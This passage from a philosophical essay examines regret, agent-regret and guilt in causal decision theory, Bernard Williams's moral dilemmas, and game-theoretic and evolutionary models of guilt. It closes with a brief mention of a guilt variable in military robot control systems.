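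Arntzenius also proposed that agents should deliberate until their opinions settle. Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* lists him, Joyce and Brad Armendt as the champions of this approach. But Arntzenius and Joyce disagree about what regret shows. Arntzenius regards the instability as a problem for causal theory, and he developed deliberational decision theory to escape it. Joyce thinks that a rational agent can choose something it knows it will regret, as long as the choice has the highest causal expected utility given all the evidence the agent has when it chooses. In some outlandish cases, the agent is sure to regret whatever it does.

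Joyce seems to be right about individual acts. If every option leads to regret, that regret can't be a decisive objection to any one of them. Schwarz discusses avoiding the regret by having decision theory recommend a state of mind, such as being undecided, instead of an act. The man in Damascus can stay undecided without regretting anything, but he will still end up in one city or the other.

But Joyce's answer leaves out that the regrets can differ in size. If the man presses the button, he will expect to have done 89 worse than if he hadn't. If he doesn't press, he will think there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so he will expect to have missed a gain of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Yet when his opinions balance, his two options look equally good. This difference in regret may be why many people still feel that he shouldn't press.

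*The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* revises causal theory so that its advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each option. The agent considers whether choosing an act is evidence that the act would make things worse, but ignores what the choice indicates about how good things already are. Pressing the button is evidence that pressing would make things worse, so the agent counts this against pressing. It gives no weight to the fact that taking only B is evidence that the million is already there.

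Other philosophers doubt that Egan's cases add much to the debate. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases refute causal theory only if Newcomb's problem already does. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, thinks Egan judges the theory using a description of the decision that is inconsistent with the one the theory uses. But Cantwell grants that the theory can recommend acts that look worse than an alternative as soon as the agent has decided on them.

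Joyce's approach faces a harder case if the man in Damascus can pay 1 to let a coin toss choose his city, and the appointment book can't predict how the coin will land. The toss gives him a 50% chance of survival, so it is worth 49 after the fee. When his opinions balance, he values each city at 50, so he keeps his money. Yet he believes that, without the coin, there is a 99% chance that Death will be in whichever city he chooses. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses this counterexample, which Ahmed presented in 2014, to argue that causal agents consider too narrow a range of ways in which the world might depend on what they do.

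The man's refusal to pay is a mistake only if the book can predict how he will resolve his indecision. If it can predict only that he will be undecided, the city it names is a guess, and there is already a 50% chance that the guess is wrong even if he doesn't pay.

### Two choices that look regrettable together

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* examines another of Ahmed's cases, in which each choice seems right but the two together look regrettable. Box A is now empty, and B contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only B. After choosing, but before seeing inside B, you must bet on whether she predicted your choice correctly. A bet that she did wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she didn't wins $75 or loses $25.

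| Your two choices | She predicted only B | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B, bet she was right | 125 | −75 |
| Take only B, bet she was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Take both, bet she was right | 25 | 25 |
| Take both, bet she was wrong | 175 | −25 |

Suppose a causal agent is confident that the predictor expects it to take only B. It also knows that it will later bet on her being right, because she nearly always is. Taking only B will then earn it 125 and taking both will earn it 25, so it takes only B. But it can see in advance that taking both and betting against her would earn 175. Ahmed argues that causal theorists can't ignore this, because they defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by saying that you shouldn't choose something you know is worse than an alternative.

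Schwarz answers that the agent controls only one choice at a time. When it chooses a box, it can't also settle how it will bet, and by the time it bets, it has already chosen the box. If it had taken both boxes, it would still have trusted the predictor, bet that she was right, and finished with $25. The agent may say that it should have taken both boxes, but Schwarz thinks this is loose talk, because changing that choice alone would have left it $100 worse off.

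## Whether guilt makes sense for someone who did what was best

An agent that loses $100 to a predictor may regret its choice, but it has harmed nobody. Guilt usually involves the thought that one has done wrong, and it is hard to see how someone who chose the best available option could have done wrong. Yet decent people often feel guilty after choosing the lesser of two evils. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that they aren't mistaken to feel this way, and that moral theories concerned only with results can't explain why.

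### Agamemnon, Jim and the lorry driver

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams discusses Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who must either sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or abandon his war and risk letting his troops starve. As Fives (2024) explains, Williams thinks that Agamemnon will do something wrong and feel regret whichever he chooses.

Williams compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If you believe that a shop is open and also that every shop is shut today, you drop whichever belief you find to be false, and nothing of it remains. If you want to attend two weddings on the same day, choosing one doesn't end your desire to attend the other, which may survive as regret. Williams thinks that moral claims are more like desires. Even if Agamemnon acts for the best, that doesn't show that his daughter had no claim on him.

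A critic can object that such conflicts are logically impossible. Suppose Agamemnon ought to spare his daughter and ought to save his army. It seems to follow that he ought to do both, an inference logicians call agglomeration. But he can't do both, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so one of the two claims must be false. Williams rejects agglomeration. It may be sensible to marry Susan, and sensible to marry Joan, but it isn't sensible to marry both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's view of moral conflict but thinks that rejecting every use of agglomeration goes too far. If you ought to feed the cat and ought to ring your mother, surely you ought to do both. Beirlaen makes the inference conditional on the principle that "ought" implies "can".

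This conflict can't arise for someone who thinks people ought simply to do whatever is best. Agamemnon's two options can't each be better than the other. If they are equally good, he may take either.

Williams's second example comes from his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). Jim arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers him, as a guest, the chance to shoot one captive himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free, and if he refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept. Williams thinks utilitarians would find it obvious that Jim should shoot, and he grants that they are probably right.

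He objects to how they reach this answer. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills twenty people whom Jim could have saved. Simply counting the dead treats a killing by Jim the same as a killing by Pedro, and so leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

In *Moral Luck*, first published in 1976, Williams describes a lorry driver who is driving carefully when a child runs into the road and is killed by his lorry. Other people will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. Williams expects him to feel agent-regret, which goes beyond a bystander's sorrow because it includes the thought that he did it. Sussman adds in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that, on Williams's view, the driver must feel a need to make amends personally, which a payment from a common insurance fund couldn't satisfy.

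The argument that emerges from these cases has four steps:

1. Decent people who have chosen the lesser evil don't just wish that things had gone otherwise. They also feel that they have something to answer for.
2. This feeling isn't a mistake.
3. If the best available act is always right, someone who has done it has nothing to answer for.
4. So a theory on which the best act is always right can't explain why the feeling isn't a mistake.

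The lorry driver fits the argument less well than Agamemnon and Jim, because he never chose between evils. Wojtowicz notes in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that philosophers often treat accidents and dilemmas separately, since someone in a dilemma knowingly chooses to do what he will regret.

### How much Jim's feelings weigh

A utilitarian could try to respect Jim's feelings by counting them. Suppose each death counts as −1, and Jim's misery after shooting the man would be as bad as two deaths. Shooting then has a value of −3 and refusing has a value of −20. His misery would have to be as bad as nineteen deaths for the two options to be equal.

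Williams argues that a strict utilitarian shouldn't count Jim's guilt when comparing outcomes. Jim is miserable because he thinks he has done wrong, and by utilitarian standards he hasn't. A utilitarian might answer that suffering counts whatever its cause. But Williams imagines a society where most people are so prejudiced against a harmless minority that its mere presence distresses them. If their distress counts, removing the minority could be right by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian who excludes their distress because it comes from views that are irrational by those standards must exclude Jim's guilt for the same reason.

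It seems too harsh to ignore all suffering that comes from a mistake. Someone who is terrified of a harmless spider is suffering, and a kind person would take the spider outside. But Williams has another objection, which applies even if the suffering counts. To weigh his horror, Jim has to treat it as an unpleasant experience he is about to have, like a headache. But to Jim, the horror expresses the thought that it would be wrong to kill this man, and he can't tell whether that is true by measuring how unpleasant the thought is. Williams thinks that someone who saw all his moral feelings this way would lose his integrity, in the literal sense of wholeness.

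Williams makes a similar point about George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but badly needs a job. If George turns down a post in a weapons laboratory, it will go to a rival who would pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian would tell George to take the post. Williams thinks this is wrong, because it requires George to set aside a commitment central to his life whenever other people's plans make that the best option.

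### Regretting what was lost

A consequentialist can reply that someone who has done the best thing still has plenty to regret. Jim's shortfall regret is zero, because no available option was better than losing one life. But he can also compare what happened with a morning on which the soldiers never came. The man's death also remains a loss in the utilitarian's sum, even though the total is as good as Jim could make it. Sussman points out that people can regret even what is logically unavoidable, as a teacher might regret that her students can't all be above the class average. Jim can likewise wish that saving nineteen people hadn't required a death.

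But anyone who reads about the shooting in a newspaper can have the same regret. To explain why Jim's regret is different, we have to count who did the killing as part of the outcome. Wojtowicz describes a rifleman in a firing squad who believes that the convict deserves to die and wants the execution to go ahead, but regrets that he killed the man himself. Firing squads often load one rifle with a blank or a wax bullet, without telling the riflemen which. This would be pointless if the riflemen could regret only that the execution happened, and not their own part in it.

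Suppose the rifleman assigns a utility of 10 to an execution carried out by someone else, 4 to an execution he carries out himself, and 0 to no execution. If the execution can't go ahead without him, he fires, because 4 is better than 0. He has maximised his utility function but can still wish that another man had done it. An outcome-maximising agent with a history-based utility function can therefore have reason for this kind of agent-regret.

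But we can't infer from those three numbers that the rifleman owes anyone an apology. Sussman raises a similar problem for philosophers who reduce agent-regret to a personal kind of regret. The lorry driver's friends may wish, for his sake, that someone else had been driving, but they won't feel they have to make amends to the child's parents.

### Guilt as a habit worth having

A consequentialist could instead accept that Jim's guilt is mistaken but argue that he is better off as someone who can feel it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick distinguished between the usefulness of an act and the usefulness of praising or blaming it. J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the other half of the 1973 book, relies heavily on this distinction. He discusses the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. Judged by its results, the blacksmith's carelessness was very wrong. But the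 blacksmith had no reason to think that so much depended on one nail, and Smart suggests that blaming him might make him so neurotic that he shoes even more horses badly. Smart thinks the blacksmith shouldn't torment himself either.

R. M. Hare developed this approach into a two-level theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the critical level, someone with enough time and information works out what would be best. People mostly live at the intuitive level, where they follow firm principles, such as not killing, because people who calculate in a hurry make mistakes and favour themselves. Someone with a good moral upbringing feels strongly about these principles, and the feelings persist even on the rare occasion when they conclude through critical thinking that they should break one.

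Peter Railton makes a related argument about motives in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). A husband who loves his wife may sometimes do less good than he could, but he should keep loving her if ceasing to love her would make things worse overall.

Suppose a strong capacity for guilt stops one person in fifty from doing 100 units of harm, an average benefit of 2 units per person. Suppose it also causes one person in a hundred to suffer 30 units of misery after a hard choice, an average loss of 0.3 units per person. The capacity is well worth having, even though that misery achieves nothing. It would be better to feel guilt only when it did some good, but people can't control their feelings that precisely.

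This argument applies less well to an agent that always picks the best option, because it has no bad choices for guilt to prevent. Guilt might still benefit the agent if other people find it easier to trust someone prone to guilt.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams objects that theories like Hare's divide a person into a theorist who values guilt for its effects and someone who feels the guilt and takes it to be about what he did. When Jim lies awake, he is thinking about the man he shot, not about how people with his conscience do less harm on average. If he came to see his guilt only as a way of reducing harm, it might fade, along with its benefits. If he can't see it that way, it isn't clear that he has accepted the theory.

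A two-level theorist can reply that living like this is painful, and imperfect at best, but not impossible or inconsistent. People often have feelings that conflict with their beliefs. In *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, Zhao describes a man from an Orthodox Jewish home who no longer thinks eating pork is wrong but still feels guilty when he orders a Cuban sandwich. He isn't contradicting himself, because his guilt isn't a considered belief.

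This reply works best if moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, because Jim can then believe he acted rightly while having a feeling that doesn't match that belief. Smart would find it harder to use, since he thinks our ultimate moral principles express our attitudes or feelings. On his view, Jim's approval of the shooting and his horror at it are two conflicting attitudes.

Even if the reply succeeds, it makes Jim's guilt look like the other man's guilt about the sandwich, a leftover from his upbringing that no longer reflects anything true, and Williams wouldn't accept that comparison.

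### Fitting guilt and useful guilt

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if its object is the way the emotion represents it. Zhao gives the example of fear, which fits when you meet a rattlesnake in the wild but not when you see a toy snake. Fear of a toy snake could be useful if it taught a child to keep out of long grass, but that wouldn't make the toy dangerous. Similarly, Jim's guilt may make him a better person, but that doesn't show he did wrong.

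According to what Zhao calls the received account, guilt represents a person as having done something morally wrong. If that account is correct, a consequentialist has to say that Jim's guilt doesn't fit what he did, however useful the guilt may be.

Parfit describes roughly the opposite case in *Reasons and Persons* and calls it blameless wrongdoing. Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. By consequentialist standards this is wrong. But she acts out of love for her child, and it would be wrong for her to make herself lose that love, because things would then go worse overall. Parfit concludes that a consequentialist can say she did wrong without blaming her. Clare's guilt would make sense if guilt requires only wrongdoing, but not if it requires that she deserve blame.

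Conversely, if we judge blame by its usefulness, Jim could be a suitable person to blame even though he acted rightly, perhaps because blaming him would discourage others from killing too readily. Smart calls the notion of *the* responsibility for an event metaphysical nonsense, and would ask instead whom it would be useful to blame. That approach may work for a court or a parent, but it is a strange account of guilt, because someone who can't forgive himself isn't worrying about whether blaming him is useful, and evidence that it isn't would hardly console him.

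### Actual and expected results

Whether the lorry driver did what was best depends on whether we count expected or actual results. Suppose his trip is worth 10, a child's death counts as −1,000,000, and the chance of killing a child on a careful drive is one in a million. Driving then has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 0 for staying at home, so by expected results he was right to drive. But a child died, which made the trip's actual value −999,990, so by actual results he should have stayed at home. Smart calls the act that is likely to be best "rational" and the act that turns out best "right", so in his terms the driver acted rationally but did the wrong thing.

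| Case | Judged by expected results | Judged by actual results |
|---|---|---|
| A careful driver kills a child | Right | Wrong |
| A drunk driver gets home quickly and harms nobody | Wrong | Right |
| Jim shoots one captive and nineteen go free | Right | Right |

If actual results determine what is wrong, and guilt requires only wrongdoing, then guilt is fitting for the driver, but also for too many other people. Suppose a shopkeeper chatted to the driver for a minute that morning, and without the chat the lorry would have passed before the child ran out. Judged by actual results, the shopkeeper also did wrong, yet nobody expects him to feel what the driver feels. Smart himself gives the example of a man who jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 to save a drowning person, and finds he has rescued Hitler. Smart thinks the rescuer did the wrong thing and perhaps deserves a medal. This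 kind of wrongness has little to do with what people ordinarily feel guilty about.

If expected results determine what is wrong, the driver did right, and his guilt needs the same kind of defence as Jim's. Switching between expected and actual results doesn't help justify Jim's guilt, because shooting is best by both standards as long as the captain keeps his word.

### Whether agent-regret is a mistake

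Williams wrote that "it would be a kind of insanity" never to have feelings like the lorry driver's. The difficulty is that the driver seems right to blame himself, while other people who know the same facts would be wrong to blame him. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* (MacKenzie 2017) describes a less terrible case. In 2006 Nick Flynn tripped on a shoelace in the Fitzwilliam Museum in Cambridge and smashed some Qing vases. We would tell Nick not to reproach himself, but we would think less of him if he didn't.

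Some philosophers think that agent-regret makes sense only if the person may have been at fault. Wojtowicz attributes this view to Daniel Jacobson's *Regret, Agency, and Error* (2013) but disagrees with it, because the lorry driver can quickly confirm that he was driving safely and still feel differently from a bystander.

The possibility of fault gives a maximiser a good reason to apologise. Sussman points out that people tend to judge themselves too kindly, and that withholding an apology you owe is much worse than giving one you don't. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 5% chance that he was at fault. If withholding an apology he owes would do 100 units of harm, and giving an unnecessary one would do 2, then staying silent does 5 units of harm on average and apologising does only 1.9.

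MacKenzie's examples suggest doubt about fault can't be the whole explanation. In one, you make clam chowder for a friend whose shellfish allergy nobody knew about, and she spends a week in hospital. You couldn't have been at fault, but you would still want to apologise. The other visitors to the museum might wonder whether they should have warned someone about the vases, but they wouldn't feel what Nick feels.

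Sussman agrees that agent-regret can be rational and offers his own explanation. The careful driver is an innocent threat to the child. If the child could have survived only by using force against him, that force would have been justified, even though he had done nothing wrong. Through bad luck, the driver and the child's family have become enemies. Afterwards they need to acknowledge together that the enmity is over. No ritual exists for this, so they borrow the ritual of apology. The driver asks for forgiveness and expects the parents to reply that there is nothing to forgive. Sussman compares this to sincerely offering to pay for dinner with his much richer father, knowing that his father will refuse.

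His account also explains why people don't feel a matching pride when they accidentally save someone. If you stop a child to ask a question and this keeps her out of the path of a lorry, you will be glad, but you won't expect her parents' gratitude. An accidental benefit doesn't make anyone your enemy, so there is nothing to repair.

A maximiser could apologise to the parents to comfort them. But it would have the same reason to apologise if someone else had been driving and the parents mistakenly blamed the maximiser. Sussman's driver apologises because the family was entitled to resist him, and a ranking of outcomes reflects such entitlements only if they affect how good the outcomes are.

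MacKenzie treats agent-regret as part of a social practice for coping with bad luck, and compares it to embarrassment. We can ask whether Nick's feelings follow the rules of the practice, and whether the practice as a whole is defensible. But it isn't reasonable to ask whether the feeling by itself fits the view that people are responsible only for what they control.

A consequentialist could accept this and judge the practice by its effects, much as Hare judges moral principles. But this invites Williams's objection to Hare again. Nick feels that he owes the museum something, which is different from thinking that his feeling is part of a useful practice.

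### Guilt without a thought of wrongdoing

Zhao argues that agent-regret is a kind of guilt, and that the standard account of guilt is wrong. When Darin Strauss was eighteen, a classmate swerved her bicycle across two lanes into the path of his car, and he killed her. The police found that he wasn't at fault. For decades he felt guilty that she was dead because he had driven down that road, but he didn't blame himself for her death.

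In Zhao's other examples, the person who feels guilty didn't do anything harmful. Elvis Presley, whose twin was stillborn, told a friend that he thought he had caused the death by absorbing more than his share of nutrients in the womb. A man whose car overturned on an icy bridge felt guilty after a firefighter fell to his death trying to reach him. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. Elvis wasn't acting in the womb, and the man on the bridge couldn't have foreseen the firefighter's death.

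Zhao proposes that guilt involves a sense that part of oneself is implicated in something bad. On this account, Jim's guilt can be fitting even though he did what was best, because he killed a man, and he need not think he should have refused. An outcome-maximising agent could also recognise its involvement in a death, so its guilt could be fitting too, if it can feel anything. Zhao adds that fitting guilt need not be deserved. Grief for a relative is also fitting, even though nobody deserves the pain of it.

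The disagreement is partly about words. Wojtowicz reserves "guilt" for cases involving fault and calls the lorry driver's feeling "agent-regret", whereas Zhao calls both feelings "guilt". They agree that someone can feel terrible about what he did without thinking he was at fault.

Zhao's account makes it easier to accept that Jim's feeling isn't a mistake. But it also makes the feeling easier for a consequentialist to accommodate, because Jim can be implicated in a death without having anything to answer for. The consequentialist still has to explain Jim's wish to make amends, since being implicated in the death doesn't by itself mean that he owes the man's family anything.

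### The maximiser who miscalculated

Self-blame is easier to make sense of when someone tried to do the best thing but miscalculated. Suppose an engineer can open a floodgate, which will certainly drown one farmer, or leave it shut, which might drown ten people in a village. She calculates a 50% chance that the village will flood, which means five deaths on average, so she opens the gate. But she misplaced a decimal point, and the chance was only 5%, or half a death on average. She can correctly think that she should have left the gate shut, and that the farmer died because she was careless.

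Strictly speaking, an outcome-maximising agent never makes such a mistake, because it always picks the option with the highest expected utility. If expected utility is calculated from the probabilities that the evidence supports, the engineer failed to maximise. If it is calculated from the probabilities she believed, she did maximise, but with a belief that she should have checked. Smart would call her act irrational either way, because he applies the word to any act based on an unreasonable belief, even if the act turns out well.

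She should have checked if checking would have prevented more expected deaths than the delay added. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this kind of slip, and a slip causes 0.5 deaths on average. Checking then prevents 0.005 expected deaths, so she should have checked if the minute it took would have added only 0.001. But if the water was rising so fast that a minute's delay would have added 0.1, she was right not to check, and her slip was closer to the lorry driver's bad luck than to negligence.

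If the engineer is a sincere moral consequentialist, opening the gate was also a moral failure by her own standard. An agent that only wants more goats in Texas can make the same kind of arithmetical mistake, but the mistake isn't a moral failure by any standard of its own. Sussman notes that we also speak of remorse for faults that aren't moral, as with buyer's remorse, and that people get angry with themselves for doing something stupid that affects nobody else. The goat-maximiser could reproach itself in this way without feeling that it had wronged anyone.

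People who chose the best option may still doubt that they did. In Williams's example, Jim wonders whether he could seize a gun and hold off the soldiers. Williams stipulates that any such attempt would get everyone killed, though he acknowledges that examples like this can restrict the options arbitrarily. A real person in Jim's position couldn't be certain that resistance would fail. He might feel guilty partly because he suspects, perhaps correctly, that he missed a way to save all twenty.

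## Building guilt into an agent

Jim's guilt comes after the shooting, when he can no longer save the man. Economists have been more interested in how people change their behaviour because they expect to feel guilty. They model this by adding a term for guilt to the utility function, and an outcome-maximising agent can use that term like any other.

### Letting someone down

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, begin with psychologists' finding that people typically feel guilty about harming those close to them or failing to live up to their expectations. In their model, a player lets another player down if his choice leaves her with less money than she expected before the game began. His utility is

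U = m − θG

where m is his own payoff, G is the amount by which he lets her down, and θ is his sensitivity to guilt. G leaves out any part of her disappointment that he couldn't have prevented.

Suppose an investor and a trustee have 1 each. If she gives him her money to invest, they will have 4 between them, and he can keep it all or split it equally. She thinks he will split it with probability τ, so she expects to get 2τ back. Keeping everything is worth 4 − 2θτ to him and splitting is worth 2, so he splits if θτ is greater than 1 and is indifferent if it equals 1.

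Trust can then be self-fulfilling. If θ is 1.5 and he believes she is 90% sure that he will split, keeping everything is worth only 1.3 to him, so he splits. At 50%, keeping everything is worth 2.5, so he keeps it. If she cares only about money, he can also infer from her decision to invest that τ is at least one half, because she wouldn't give up her 1 unless she expected at least 1 back. A trustee who works this out will split whenever θ is 2 or more.

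The term makes his choice depend on her expectations as well as on what happens to her. If she expects nothing, he can't let her down, so he keeps the 4 however sensitive he is to guilt. Avoiding guilt can even leave the other person worse off. In one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Ann gains nothing herself but chooses between giving Bob 5 and giving him an equal chance of 12 or nothing, which averages 6. If Bob expects her to take the risk, he expects 6, so the risky option leaves him 6 short half the time, or 3 short on average. The safe option leaves him only 1 short. If Ann cares about guilt at all, she chooses the safe option, even though Bob gets less on average.

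Battigalli and Dufwenberg also model "guilt from blame", in which a player dislikes being blamed. Suppose Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each have a chance to steal it. Cleo expects both to leave it alone. If Ann cares about letting Cleo down, stealing gains her 2 and guilt subtracts 2θ, so she refrains if θ is more than 1. Now suppose she cares only about blame. Cleo will find her money gone without knowing who took it. If she suspects Ann and Bob equally, Ann bears half the blame, so guilt subtracts only θ and Ann refrains only if θ is more than 2. With θ at 1.5, Ann would leave the money alone in the first case and steal it in the second.

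In experiments, people who think that others expect more from them tend to be more generous, as guilt aversion predicts. But Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) pointed out that this correlation could come from a false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do. Someone who already intends to share may assume that everyone considers sharing normal, and therefore believe that the recipient expects it. In that case, the intention to share would cause the belief rather than result from it.

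### Before and after the harm

A builder can save 4 by driving his digger through a neighbour's hedge instead of going round, but his utility function subtracts 5 for guilt if he destroys the hedge. Driving through is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so he goes round. If driving through would save him 7, it is worth 7 − 5 = 2, and he destroys the hedge.

Once the hedge is gone, the guilt of 5 appears in the total for every option, so it cancels out, as does the 60 already spent on the boat. If the builder can do nothing about the hedge, his next choice is the same as if he had never touched it.

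But suppose he can replant the hedge at a cost of 3, which would lower his guilt from 5 to 1. Replanting is worth −3 − 1 = −4 and doing nothing is worth −5, so he replants. The 1 he can't remove is there whichever he chooses, so it still cancels. Only the 4 he can remove affects his decision, so he would replant at any cost below 4.

The chance to repair damage also weakens the deterrent. A builder who foresees that he will replant expects to lose 4 in all from the damage, not 5. If he would gain 4.5 by driving through, he would go round an irreplaceable hedge but destroy one that he could replant. This may be reasonable if replanting makes up for most of the harm.

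The builder's choice can depend on whether the guilt term measures what he did or how he feels. Suppose he could take a pill that would make him forget the hedge but lower his utility by 1. If the 5 stands for the pain of remembering, taking the pill gives him −1 and replanting gives him −4, so he takes the pill. If the 5 stands for having destroyed the hedge and left it unrepaired, forgetting doesn't reduce it, so he replants. In the second case his utility function is history-based, and his neighbour would presumably prefer him to have that one because it leads him to repair the damage.

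A term for blame can stop working even sooner. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's games, Ann can stop at once, which gives Bob 2. If she continues, Bob can stop and take 1. If he continues too, she can share, so each gets 3, or grab 6 and leave him nothing. Suppose Bob expects her to stop at once. If she reaches the last choice and cares about letting him down, grabbing is worth 6 − 2θ to her, so she shares if θ is more than 1.5.

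If Ann cares only about blame, she grabs for any value of θ. Bob blames her according to how far she meant to let him down at the start. When she chose to continue, she expected him to stop and take 1 instead of the 2 he was counting on, so he blames her for a shortfall of 1. Sharing later can't change that, so the blame is the same whether she grabs or shares and doesn't affect her choice.

### Guilt or a price on harm

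A builder with no conscience would make the same choices if he had paid a deposit of 5 that he would lose by destroying the hedge, and would get 4 of it back if he replanted. Nobody could tell from his choices alone whether he had a guilt term or a deposit. Being reluctant to do harm and willing to repair it is therefore not enough to show guilt.

The builder who destroys the hedge to save 7 also doesn't think he made a mistake. He counted the guilt, judged the damage worth it, and would do the same again. Guilt usually includes the thought that one has done wrong, which this builder doesn't think, though on Zhao's broader account his part in the damage might be enough for guilt.

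The term doesn't measure feeling either. Battigalli and Dufwenberg assume only that a player tries to maximise the expected value of the utility in their formula. They note that he doesn't "experience" this utility, because he may never learn what the others expected or how the game ended. The trustee could split the money, move abroad and never find out whether the investor had expected a split.

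### Why a maximiser might want guilt

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that being visibly prone to guilt can be an advantage, because other people can see that you will be reluctant to cheat them. The traveller in Parfit's desert would have got his lift if he had been visibly prone to guilt.

In the trust game, a trustee known to be prone to guilt gets 2, because the investor trusts him and he splits the money. A trustee known to feel no guilt gets 1, because the investor keeps her money. But a trustee who hides his lack of guilt gets 4. Suppose investors trust guilt-prone trustees with probability p and guiltless ones with probability q. A guilt-prone trustee then earns 1 + p on average, and a guiltless one earns 1 + 3q, so the guilt-prone trustee earns more only if p is more than three times q. If investors trust the guilt-prone 90% of the time and the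 guiltless 20% of the time, the guilt-prone earn 1.9 on average and the guiltless earn 1.6. If the guiltless learn to look sorry and win trust 40% of the time, they earn 2.2, more than the guilt-prone.

Like the aversion to breaking promises, the guilt term in a fixed utility function must have been there from the start, perhaps put there by evolution or a designer. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) report that the biologist Robert Trivers also thought guilt evolved because it makes cheating less attractive. Frank added that the tendency is so strong that people avoid cheating even those they are unlikely to deal with again. Pereira and colleagues think guilt could equally have developed through culture, as a tool for getting people to cooperate.

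### When guilt survives in evolutionary models

*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) discusses why evolution would favour guilt despite its immediate disadvantages. Part of the answer may be that guilt helps repair cooperation after mistakes. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma copy each other's last move, earning 3 points each per round while both cooperate. If one defects by accident, they start taking turns exploiting each other, and each alternates between 5 points and 0, an average of 2.5. An apology that loses a player 1 point but restores cooperation is worthwhile if many rounds remain.

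Models like this contain players, strategies and payoffs, but no emotions. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* argues that we can still learn about guilt from them. If evolution favours a behaviour, and guilt causes that behaviour in humans, evolution should favour guilt as well. This inference is weaker if something else could cause the same behaviour more easily. For example, a player who feels nothing could also work out that an apology is worth 1.

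Pereira and colleagues test when guilt can spread. Their players meet for a fixed number of rounds, Ω. In the simplest version, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. A guilt-prone player loses γ after defecting. This self-punishment doesn't benefit the other player.

The strategy that matters most is that of a penitent, who defects in the first round, pays γ, and cooperates from then on. If penitents feel guilty however the other player behaves, plain defectors, who never feel guilt, exploit them and take over the population. Penitents can do well only if they don't feel guilty towards defectors who show no guilt themselves. Against such players, they simply go on defecting. Even then, the cost of guilt must satisfy

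c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

If b = 2, c = 1 and the game lasts ten rounds, γ must be between 1 and 9. When two penitents meet, each loses γ once and then gains 1 in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 9 − γ. Two plain defectors get 0, as does a penitent who meets a plain defector. Being a penitent is therefore an advantage only if γ is less than 9.

The lower limit on γ keeps out players who accept the guilt penalty and carry on defecting. Each time such a player defects again, it keeps the 1 unit of payoff it would have given up by cooperating, but loses another γ. If γ is less than 1, the player comes out ahead and exploits those whose guilt leads them to cooperate.

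The formula compares strategies two at a time. When all the strategies competed in a population of 100, whose members tended to copy whoever was doing better, penitents were the most common type over a narrower range of γ. That range was about 1 to 1.5 times c when b was twice c, and about 1 to 5 times c when b was four times c. Guilt also has to come fairly soon. If it affects players only from their fourth wrong, the upper limit in the ten-round example falls from 9 to 6.

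This kind of guilt is peculiar because every player who feels it has done wrong deliberately, and feels bad only if the other player has cooperated or shows guilt too. The lorry driver's guilt doesn't depend on whether the child's parents feel guilty. In the model, γ works more like a signal, an amount players give up to show that they are worth cooperating with. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* similarly treats an apology as an honest expression of guilt and a sign of commitment to future cooperation.

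A calculating player with no guilt would also pay the fee, because 9 − γ is better than nothing. But it would defect in the last round, when the other player could no longer respond. A maximiser whose utility function subtracted more than 1 for defecting would cooperate to the end.

Pereira and colleagues assume that players can observe one another's guilt without losing any payoff. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) subtracts an amount, s, from a player's payoff for each check. With the same numbers, penitents who check have an advantage over plain defectors only if γ + 11s is less than 9. The 11 is the sum of one check when a penitent meets another penitent and ten checks, one per round, when it meets a plain defector. If γ is 1.1, s must be below about 0.72.

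Checking lowers a penitent's payoff, so penitents who don't check do better than those who do. But plain defectors then exploit the non-checkers, and penitents who check can displace the defectors, which starts the cycle again. In populations where everyone meets everyone else, penitents who don't check never become established.

Guilt-prone players can survive if players meet only their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 players on a grid, each with four neighbours. With b = 2 and a low cost of checking, penitents who checked were the most common type when γ was between about 1 and 8. In networks of 1,000 players where a few players had very many connections, penitents who didn't check also became common when b was 4. They survived by clustering with other guilt-prone players and cooperators, where they met fewer defectors. None of these players made accidental mistakes, so the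 results concern guilt about deliberate defection.

### A guilt variable for military robots

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presents a prototype adaptor that uses a number called "guilt" to change a robot's behaviour during a mission. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) explains how it works. A separate component, the "ethical governor", is meant to stop the robot from carrying out attacks that break the laws of war. The adaptor deals with attacks that have gone worse than expected.

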